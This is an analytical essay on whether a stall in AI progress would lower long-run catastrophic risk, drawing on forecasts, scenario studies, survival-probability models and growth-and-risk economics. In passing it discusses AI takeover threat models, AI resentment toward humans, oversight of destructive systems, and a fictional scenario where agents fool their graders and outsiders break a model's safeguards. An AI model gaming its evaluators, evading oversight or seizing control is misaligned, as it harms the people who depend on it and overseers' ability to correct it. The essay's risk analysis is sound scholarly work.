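# Would a Plateau in AI Capabilities Lower Long-Run Catastrophic Risk?

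## What a plateau is and what it would have to change

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period of years in which the most capable systems stop gaining important abilities. Commentators have predicted one many times, and some conclude that people therefore need not worry that AI might one day kill millions or end human civilisation. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier, milder version of this argument. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), he held that nobody has a proper measure of intelligence, so talk of its exponential growth makes no sense, and that humanity has plenty of time.

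Most of the debate is about whether AI progress will stall, and far fewer people ask how a stall would affect catastrophic risk. A plateau could remove the danger, delay it, or replace it with a different one, depending largely on the kind of plateau.

The stall is hypothetical, though, and at the end of 2026 progress is speeding up. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

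AI itself seems to be causing part of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one would not surprise METR. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

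Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes such projections by comparing them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's tests are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a decent reason to distrust the steepest forecasts, but it is not a sign that progress has stalled. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

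### Cause, scope and length

AI progress could reach a technical plateau, where it stops because nobody knows how to continue. This would happen if larger models no longer bring worthwhile gains, or if chips, electricity or training data run short, and no new idea turns up in time.

Progress could also stop because funding dries up. In the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies that fail to earn this back may cut their spending sharply. Such a collapse is traditionally called an "AI winter", which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines as a period of reduced funding and interest. Governments could also stop progress by a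 ban or a treaty, which would make the plateau an enforced halt. In practice these causes will overlap, since disappointing results drive investors away and the lost funding leads to more disappointing results.

A plateau's scope matters as much as its cause. It may cover one basic approach to building AI or the whole field. Today's leading systems are large language models, which developers train to predict text and then improve by rewarding correct answers. If that approach stopped producing gains next year, researchers working on other approaches would continue, possibly with more colleagues and attention than they have now.

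The earlier AI winters ended. A plateau could last three years, fifty years, or forever, and we couldn't tell which when it began.

### Two written scenarios

The most detailed official description of a stall comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which developed four scenarios for 2030 and worked with the International AI Safety Report to include them there. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They answer questions well and handle short, clearly defined jobs, but they still invent facts, lose track of long tasks and barely learn from experience. The paper lists several possible causes: limits of current methods, a fall in investment, public caution, or policy that stalls development on purpose or by accident.

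Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against a plateau. Making models larger already seemed to be yielding less than developers had hoped, and the gains from training models to reason might not extend beyond mathematics and code. On the other hand, the record of algorithmic invention makes at least some advance by 2030 likely, and scaling still brings some improvement even when the gains are disappointing. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts on which path was most likely.

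The OECD scenario assumes that progress stops once AI can manage tasks twice as long as it could in 2025, which means four hours for software work. METR's figure of 27 hours is already far above this, even allowing for differences between the two sets of tasks. A plateau therefore has to be described by the level of capability at which it begins as well as by how long it lasts. One that began now would freeze the frontier (the most capable AI in existence at a given time) well above the level in the OECD scenario, and each month of progress raises the level at which a later one could begin.

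Hobbs and colleagues compare a plateau in AI capabilities to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. The comparison also supports two points they do not make. Faster flight remained possible, as military jets and Concorde showed, but few passengers would pay Concorde's fares. Air traffic also grew many times over while passenger aircraft got no faster.

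AI could follow the same course. In the OECD scenario, companies keep adopting existing systems and building applications on them throughout the stall. They would have plenty left to adopt, because use lags behind what the systems can do. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach wide use. So even if the most advanced models stopped improving, costs could still fall, availability could widen, and more people, well-intentioned or not, could learn how to get the most out of a model.

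"Slow Burn", one of the five futures in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, resembles the OECD stall but is milder. Progress slows without stopping, and AI causes less disruption. Whether slower progress must come with less disruption is the question in dispute.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, describes a plateau through a fictional timeline in *The future of AI*. Developers run out of good text on the internet, AI agents learn to fool the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors lose confidence during a trade war. In the scenario, progress flattens by late 2026, which did not happen. Small models keep improving as developers compress the leading ones until they run on a phone. Then, in 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI risks everything on a last training run with five times the computing power of any previous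 public model.

The story has two endings. In "A bright winter" the run brings modest gains and AI shares crash. The slower pace gives people time to adapt. Doctors learn to cross-check what the software recommends, and large firms build AI defences against rising cybercrime. In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds. Four months later a competitor has a comparable model and makes it free to download, outsiders break its safeguards by December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

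The two endings share every event up to the middle of 2027. A minister in that world who looked at the curve in early 2027 would have seen the same flat line in both cases, and could not have told from it whether the plateau would last the year. These futures are invented and prove nothing about the real one.

### Better at the wrong things

A plateau might not show up as a flat line, although the discussion so far assumes it would. Chess engines improve every year. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, yet nobody expects a later version to take over a government. Chess software has clearly not plateaued on a rating list, but on an exam that is half chess and half tax law, its score would stay at 50 per cent however strong its chess became.

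One school of thought expects large language models to go the same way. They might keep improving at some things but stay bad at others, including whatever an AI needs to transform the world. Anyone waiting for headline scores to flatten would miss this kind of plateau. It counts as a plateau only because the definition includes the word "important", and for the question of risk, the important abilities are those that affect the chance of catastrophe. These probably include pursuing a plan for weeks, coping with situations unlike anything in training, and finding flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids.

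The evidence for such lopsided growth is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024, when the first models trained to reason step by step came out, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is hard to check. Kinniment and colleagues, however, see improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. The chess pattern is possible, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is happening.

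The opposite mismatch can also occur, with general progress stalling while dangerous capabilities improve. The OECD paper includes a stall scenario called "AI as a Narrow Tool". On the OECD's scale of one to five, where five is roughly human level, problem solving rises from two to three and the other eight abilities stay where they were. The tools that might advance in this scenario include coding assistants and design software for biology. The paper reasonably classes this as stalled progress because general ability has hardly changed, but someone who mainly fears a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not call it a plateau.

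### A barrier and a ban

The same chart of frontier AI capabilities, rising until 2027 and then flat for twenty years, could result from researchers hitting a barrier or from governments signing and enforcing a treaty.

The barrier stops everyone at the same point, including secret military programmes, criminal groups and cautious companies, and it needs no inspections. (A cost barrier is weaker, as Concorde showed.) The treaty restrains only those who sign it and comply. A country that stays out or cheats can go further, and some will be tempted to, since people in that world believe further progress is possible.

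The barrier's safety advantage over a treaty looks smaller given that everyone who can afford to search for a way past the barrier is still doing so. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a technical stall could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance, in which case thousands of well-paid people would spend the plateau trying to end it. A treaty can outlaw much of that search, though how much depends on the drafting. A cap on the size of training runs, for instance, leaves researchers free to look for better algorithms on small machines, and may even push them to do so.

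A technical plateau and one imposed by treaty also end differently. A technical plateau ends with a discovery, which comes at a time nobody can predict and which the discoverer may keep secret for months. A treaty can have an expiry date, or conditions that its members debate in public, though it can also collapse within a week if war breaks out. Still, governments that run such a treaty will have inspectors, some record of where the chips are, and a shared idea of what they are afraid of. If progress stalls only for technical reasons, none of this exists unless somebody builds it, and the lack of progress makes it harder to explain why anybody should.

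A collapse of funding falls somewhere between the two. It would stop only developers who depend on investors, and without a legal ban, a single rich government could resume work whenever it chose. The end of the pause would be easier to see coming, at least in the private sector, because companies seldom raise tens of billions of dollars in secret.

### Which risk, and over how long

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills millions of people or more. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as rule by machines that nobody can switch off. Even a terrible catastrophe normally leaves survivors who can rebuild, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the step from catastrophe to an existential outcome as a separate problem.

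A plateau may well reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than the risk of an engineered pandemic. To take permanent control from humanity, an AI would presumably need abilities that no present system has, so a plateau below that level would rule out a takeover for as long as the plateau lasted. A group that wanted to release an engineered virus would need much less capable AI, and might find it in systems that would still be available during a plateau.

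"Long-run" risk is the chance that such an event happens at any time over many decades or centuries, which can be very different from the chance in the next few years. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI would have arrived in 2030, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster on arrival, but a plateau delays it until 2050. The risk from that AI before 2040 drops from 10 per cent to zero, but the risk before 2100 is still 10 per cent unless somebody has used the extra twenty years to reduce it.

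The sceptic's inference therefore holds only if the plateau begins while AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands, and either lasts permanently or leaves people better able to handle what comes after it.

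## Whether a stall removes the danger or postpones it

People who infer safety from a stall seldom write the inference out. In full it runs:

1. Present methods of building AI will stall below a dangerous level of capability.
2. No other method will pass that level within the period that matters.
3. AI systems below that level cannot cause a catastrophe.
4. So the risk of catastrophe from AI is negligible.

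Nearly all the evidence for a plateau, such as disappointing models or a shortage of training data, bears only on (1). Even if someone proved that large language models had reached their limit, another method might still go further, and the existing models might already be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Doubts about language models

The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes about as good a case as any that AI progress is stalling. It argues that adding data and computing power during training had begun to bring smaller gains, and that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released after its GPT-5 project ran into trouble, was only a modest improvement. This evidence is now out of date, because the length of tasks AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has risen steeply since then.

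Researchers' opinions may be better evidence. Brookings cites a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans. But the question covered only current approaches, and most of the doubters Brookings names recommend another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to bring back symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit rules. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun want machines to learn by interacting with the world. David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI agents to generate their own training data through experience. These people support (1) while working against (2). LeCun himself forecast a delay, with general intelligence arriving in years, maybe decades.

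People can have a low opinion of present AI methods and still worry about AI. Marcus, for example, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

If the doubters are right, the AI that eventually transforms the world won't be a language model. We still wouldn't know what it will be, or whether anybody will be able to control it. We should feel safer only if we have some reason to think it will be easier to control than a language model, and the failure of language models isn't such a reason. The worry about control is also older than language models. Brookings recounts that the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and that in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his example of an AI that turns the world into paper clips. Neither argument depends on how the machine works inside.

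A stall in language models should make us more confident that transformative AI won't arrive next year. It is much weaker evidence about AI twenty years from now, because AI research has changed drastically in the past twenty.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI. They start with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

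Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways to do it. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research and enforces the ban. Under "alignment", extremely powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying us. Under "oversight", some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

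Each story has its own difficulty. A ban needs every country to agree, though each would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to work even though AI systems would compete with humans for resources and would feel resentment, or something that functions like it, toward humans who plan to dominate them. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

Cappelen and colleagues argue against a technical plateau on the grounds that AI at roughly human level could help to improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. They add that performance has so far risen predictably with computing power. Sceptics usually object that planning ability won't come from scaling and that human-written text is running out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these objections may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia, and they are asking about survival over a few thousand years.

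This is the paper's most useful point for judging (2). It shows that today's obstacles are poor evidence about the year 3000, but not that anybody will get past them. Extra time won't help if an obstacle is a law of nature, like those that rule out perpetual-motion machines.

A sceptic also has to prove more over a longer horizon. Fairly ordinary evidence about budgets and training data can support (2) for the next ten years, but the conclusion then covers only those ten years. To reach "negligible" over the long run, the sceptic has to rule out every method that anyone might invent in that time, including methods invented with the help of existing AI.

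### Multiplying the chances

Cappelen and colleagues turn the four stories into a calculation. They treat each as a layer of protection and assume that humanity perishes only if all four fail. If *t* is the chance of a technical plateau, *c* the chance of a ban given that there is no technical plateau, *a* the chance of alignment given that both of those fail, and *o* the chance that oversight works given that everything else has failed, then

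P(doom) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

They work this through for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
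| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates differ by only a factor of nine on each layer. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of about three.) Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties they describe make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable, and put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Even someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of either of the two kinds of plateau needs at least a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the total risk below 5 per cent.

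The formula also shows the error in treating evidence for (1) as evidence for the whole argument. For the "cultural plateau fan", the probability that the last three layers all fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 per cent. If this person becomes 95 per cent sure of a permanent technical plateau, the chance of doom drops to 2.5 per cent. But if the 95 per cent applies only to language models, and the chance that nothing else ever gets past the barrier is 30 per cent (a figure invented for this example), then *t* is 0.95 × 0.3, or 28.5 per cent, and the chance of doom is 36 per cent, even though the evidence about language models is equally strong.

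Critics dispute these numbers. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the list may omit some survival stories, such as one in which well-behaved AI systems keep the dangerous ones in check, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A list of the obvious reasons to stay away will miss a few strange ones, but the guess will still be decent. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) denies that the three have shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity at all.

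*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, questions the use of single probabilities. It gives the example of a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. The confidence that a star will come up is one in six, the plausibility that it could is four in six, and the difference between them measures ignorance. A permanent technical plateau looks similar, because little evidence shows that one will happen or rules it out.

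All three objections could change the final figure a great deal, but *t* affects it in the same way whatever the rest of the calculation gives. A technical plateau reduces the risk in proportion to the chance that it is permanent, and if it ends, humanity must rely on the other layers.

### Danger below the barrier

The sceptic still needs (3), that systems below the barrier are harmless. How plausible this is depends on where the barrier lies. Cappelen and colleagues think a proof that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything) is impossible shouldn't reassure the many people who picture the danger that way. If millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, controlled much of the economy and weaponry, conflict between them and humans could destroy humanity. The term for this in the philosophical literature is "supernumerosity".

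This scenario is a sketch of a possibility, and it relies on people first handing over the weapons. But a plateau at human level would leave this route open, so capabilities would have to stall some way below human level for the plateau to be reassuring. The room for that shrinks as models improve.

Misuse further lowers the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, because a terrorist group supplies its own goals and much of its own skill. Cappelen and colleagues account for this in their definition of a technical plateau, which must also rule out AI powerful enough to let such a group destroy humanity. They allow that if a weak system gives a little extra help to a group that was already very powerful, the destruction might count as having some other cause.

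That is a sensible way to keep the categories tidy, but it makes (3) true by definition. Before calling a flat curve of AI capabilities a technical plateau, one would have to show that the systems on the flat part can't help anyone kill on that scale. The definition also concerns only the destruction of humanity, so a stall could meet it and still leave AI that helps somebody kill ten million people.

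The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different objection. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she separates decisive risks, in which somebody with central control sets off a disaster, from risks that accumulate as many connected systems grow fragile. She compares the second kind, which requires neither a rogue AI nor a terrorist, to a financial crisis that no single bank causes. Banks gradually hold less cash in reserve, nothing happens for years because they can borrow from each other, and then a shock that the system would once have absorbed brings it down. If governments, armies and companies come to depend on AI in the same way, society could become fragile even if AI capabilities plateau, because the danger grows with use.

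Cappelen and colleagues reply to Vredenburgh that if relatively weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, they would not call it a technical plateau, because the AI would have turned out to be powerful enough. So the two sides disagree little in substance. Vredenburgh offers an analogy but doesn't estimate how likely such a collapse is. Societies also notice some kinds of fragility; central banks, for example, now run stress tests. But she has described a way for (1) and (2) to be true while (4) is false.

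### What sceptics expect over a thousand years

If sceptics believed in a permanent plateau, their risk forecasts should stay low however far ahead they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, published in March 2024, describes an experiment that lets us check this. For eight weeks in 2023, the institute had eleven people sceptical about AI risk work with eleven who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, and all the concerned participants were specialists in the field. Both groups read background material, argued in writing and on calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

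Neither side changed its forecast much. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, traces the dispute mainly to different beliefs about causes and forecasts, and much less to moral differences.

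The gap narrowed when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters caused by AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists these as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below four on a ten-point scale. The concerned group put the chance of at least one happening in the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

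The two groups differed sharply on timing, with the sceptics mostly expecting the trouble later. The concerned group's figure was 35 per cent for the period before 2100, 3 per cent for the following century and 1 per cent for 2200 to 3023. The sceptics' figures for the same periods were 7.6, 12 and 20 per cent, which add up to more than 30 because each is a separate median.

Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition of disaster, not the longer horizon. The concerned group's figure for 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics' under the narrow definition, but less than five times under the wide one. Extending the horizon to a thousand years then reduced the ratio to 1.3. It is unclear from the thousand-year figures how much of the sceptics' 30 per cent is extinction, because those figures cover the whole set of disasters.

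Few of these sceptics expected a plateau. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent, slightly above the concerned group's 88. But they doubted that such AI would soon run the world. Some expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, and some thought physical skills would lag behind. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the eleven sceptics said it never would.

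Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about something close to a stall. If worldwide corporate investment in AI fell by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, the median sceptic would lower their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues say many sceptics expect AI to become very powerful eventually, and a slowdown would make them more confident that this will be postponed past 2100, the end of the period the question covers.

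The sceptics gave a 4 per cent chance that human misuse of AI would cause the collapse in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave only 2 per cent. So someone can think an AI takeover this century is very unlikely and still reject (3).

Forecasts from twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed, can't settle what will happen by the year 3023, and many of them said they had little confidence in such distant forecasts. The study is better evidence about what sceptics believe. At least the careful sceptics in this study thought the risk was low this century but substantial later.

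### The best case for the sceptics

A sceptic has a stronger case if they argue that the barrier is fundamental than if they only point to a flat capability curve. Cappelen and colleagues discuss one version of this argument, which holds that intelligence consists of many abilities, such as learning, reasoning and using language, rather than a single quantity. Improvements in each may not add up to anything that deserves the name superintelligence. They answer with Bostrom's suggestion of a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human but a trillion times faster. This idea seems coherent even if intelligence has no common scale.

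According to Brookings, the philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence requires sentience, and that language models contain nothing that could support feelings. If she is right, no amount of computing power will give language models general intelligence in her sense of the term. But a system without feelings would still be dangerous if it could find flaws in the software of a power grid.

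A law of nature might forbid minds far beyond ours, but it is harder to see how one could forbid machines that match us, because the human brain is a physical object that already performs at that level. Human-level machines could still be dangerous in large enough numbers.

More often, people who want to set the risk aside argue that it is far off. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the further ahead we forecast, the faster the unknowns multiply, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends working on existing systems and their immediate successors, and building institutions that can deal with new risks as we learn more about them.

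This position is much stronger than the argument from stagnation because it does not need (2) or (3). Its proponents accept that the danger may come and claim only that people closer to it will know better what to do. Brookings openly takes this view, saying that there is "plenty of time" and that developers must eventually face the problem. A long plateau would help the argument, since safety work done now on a machine nobody can yet describe may turn out to be useless.

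But waiting makes sense only if those better-informed people will learn what they need early enough to act on it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* objects that dangerous AI might come earlier than expected, in which case preparation that waits for clear signs will be too late. This is hard to judge during a stall because nobody can tell how long the stall will last. Some preparations, such as training specialists or agreeing on who may inspect a data centre, also take decades and don't depend on the details of the machine, so they are poor candidates for delay even if the distant risk is small. One of the institute's sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance.

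## The risk of standing still and the risk of moving on

During a plateau in AI capabilities, the world would still face risks from nuclear weapons, virology laboratories, and whatever AI existed when progress stopped. Whether a plateau lowers long-run risk depends on how the danger of staying at one level of technology compares with the danger of moving to the next.

### How small risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative risk, *H*, and the probability of surviving is e^(−*H*). *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, which put the hazard of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, *H* reaches 0.1 after a century, and the chance that humanity has died out is 9.5 per cent. After a thousand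 years, the chance is 63 per cent.

Under any constant hazard, however small, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time. For humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely, the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough that the cumulative hazard, *H*, stays below some finite limit. A hazard that halves every century falls fast enough, but one that halves only each time the elapsed time doubles does not, because *H* still grows without limit.

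In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and it doesn't generally grow if the move takes longer.

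AI can create both kinds of risk. Building the first system able to overpower humanity would be a step risk, while living for decades among systems that can help somebody make a weapon is a state risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. But he was writing in 2014, so his judgement doesn't cover a plateau that begins with the systems of 2026.

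### Why permanent stagnation ends badly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster. They start with a model in which the hazard, δ(*A*), depends only on the overall level of technology, *A*. Technology includes dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as vaccines, so the hazard may rise or fall as *A* grows. In the model, the hazard never reaches zero and *A* grows without limit.

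Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over time, but one can equally add it up over levels of technology:

*H* = ∫ δ(*A*ₜ) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) × (1 / speed at *A*) d*A*

Here the speed is how much technology improves per year, so dividing by it gives the time spent at each level. The world has to pass through every level anyway, and speed affects only how long it stays there. If it spends ten years at a level where the hazard is 0.5 per cent a year, that level contributes 0.05 to *H*. At double the speed, it spends five years there and the level contributes 0.025.

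Faster progress lowers *H* if *H* is finite, even when reaching a riskier level sooner makes the next few years more dangerous. If *H* is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speedup doesn't change that.

Stagnation is the extreme case of slow progress. If the world stays at one level of technology forever, the hazard at that level persists and catastrophe eventually becomes certain, even if continued progress might have avoided it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

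"Certain" sounds worse than it is, though, because catastrophe is eventually certain on a plateau with any hazard above zero. The paper cites an estimate that natural events such as asteroid strikes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. A plateau with a yearly hazard of one in 870,000 would also end in certain catastrophe, but after 870,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that civilisation can have a longer life expectancy if it stagnates at a primitive level than if it grows, in cases where growth never makes the world safe enough.

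The model so far gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists have proposed for pollution. Survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, and they think the evidence supports this condition.

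In their main simulation, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today, keeps rising for about 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing technology for ten years and then carrying on would lower it by about as much.

A permanent freeze takes longer to do harm. The annual hazard would stay at today's 0.1 per cent, while on the growth path it would first climb to about 0.165 per cent. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that standing still is safer for about the first three centuries. After a thousand years, the probability of catastrophe is 63 per cent under a freeze, compared with at most 35 per cent on the growth path. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* similarly argues that stagnation might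 be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high.

### What stagnation avoids

If the danger comes from inventing and deploying new technologies, stopping removes it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy whoever draws them. The economist Charles Jones compares it to Russian roulette, where each new technology is another pull of the trigger.

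Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years spent facing it, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is above 1, running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, so faster progress increases the total hazard; if ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces it. A policy response can shift the balance further in favour of speed. But in each case the hazard is zero when progress stops, and they accept that complete stagnation is the safest path when all risk is of this kind.

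The world presumably faces both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), they explain that transition risk can limit the safest speed, but that this speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

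This conclusion depends on looking infinitely far ahead. Suppose moving on carried a 90 per cent chance of extinction, with perfect safety afterwards if humanity survived, while standing still carried a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction each year. Moving on would be safer only over periods longer than about 230,000 years. Few people would take that gamble, even among those who care a great deal about their descendants.

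### A worked example

More moderate numbers, also invented, illustrate the trade-off over periods that people plan for. Suppose that staying at the present level carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, while moving on carries a one-off risk of 10 per cent and then 0.01 per cent a year. The table gives the chance that a catastrophe has happened by a given year. The last column assumes that people wait twenty years and use the time to cut the one-off risk to 5 per cent.

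| Years from now | Stand still | Move on now | Wait 20 years, then move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| 55 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 63.2% | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 18.6% | 17.2% |

In the example, standing still is safer for about 55 years and more dangerous after that. Two people who accept all of its numbers will still disagree about a plateau if one is asking about the next thirty years and the other about the next three hundred.

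The twenty-year wait lowers total risk here, but only because people use the time to reduce the one-off risk. Each year of waiting carries a hazard of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, which adds 0.038 to *H* over twenty years. To offset this, the one-off risk has to fall from 10 per cent to below about 6.5 per cent.

In general, let *s* be the yearly hazard of standing still and *m* the yearly hazard after moving on. Let *p* be the one-off risk of moving now and *q* the one-off risk after a delay of *D* years. The delay lowers total risk if

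(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*) > e^((*s* − *m*) × *D*)

When all the risks are small, this is roughly *p* − *q* > (*s* − *m*) × *D*, which means the one-off risk has to fall by more than the extra hazard that builds up during the delay. The condition is the same for every time horizon that extends beyond the delay, so people who disagree about how far ahead to look can still agree about a twenty-year pause.

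The inequality also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. Even if research removed the one-off risk completely, so that *q* was zero, a delay of more than about 55 years would add more risk than it removed. This limit is very sensitive to the hazard of standing still. If the hazard were 0.02 per cent a year instead of 0.2, the limit would be more than a thousand years. Also, *q* is not necessarily smaller than *p*. If the transition becomes more dangerous during the delay, waiting increases the one-off risk as well as adding the yearly hazard.

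### If defences keep improving

The example assumes that the hazard of standing still never changes, but people can make a world safer without making it more advanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this in a counterexample to their own result. The hazard is *A* × *x*, where *x* = 1/(1 + *t*)² represents policies and tools that protect people better each year regardless of *A*. If technology, *A*, grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Speeding up growth from a *k* below 1 to a *k* above 1 therefore makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible.

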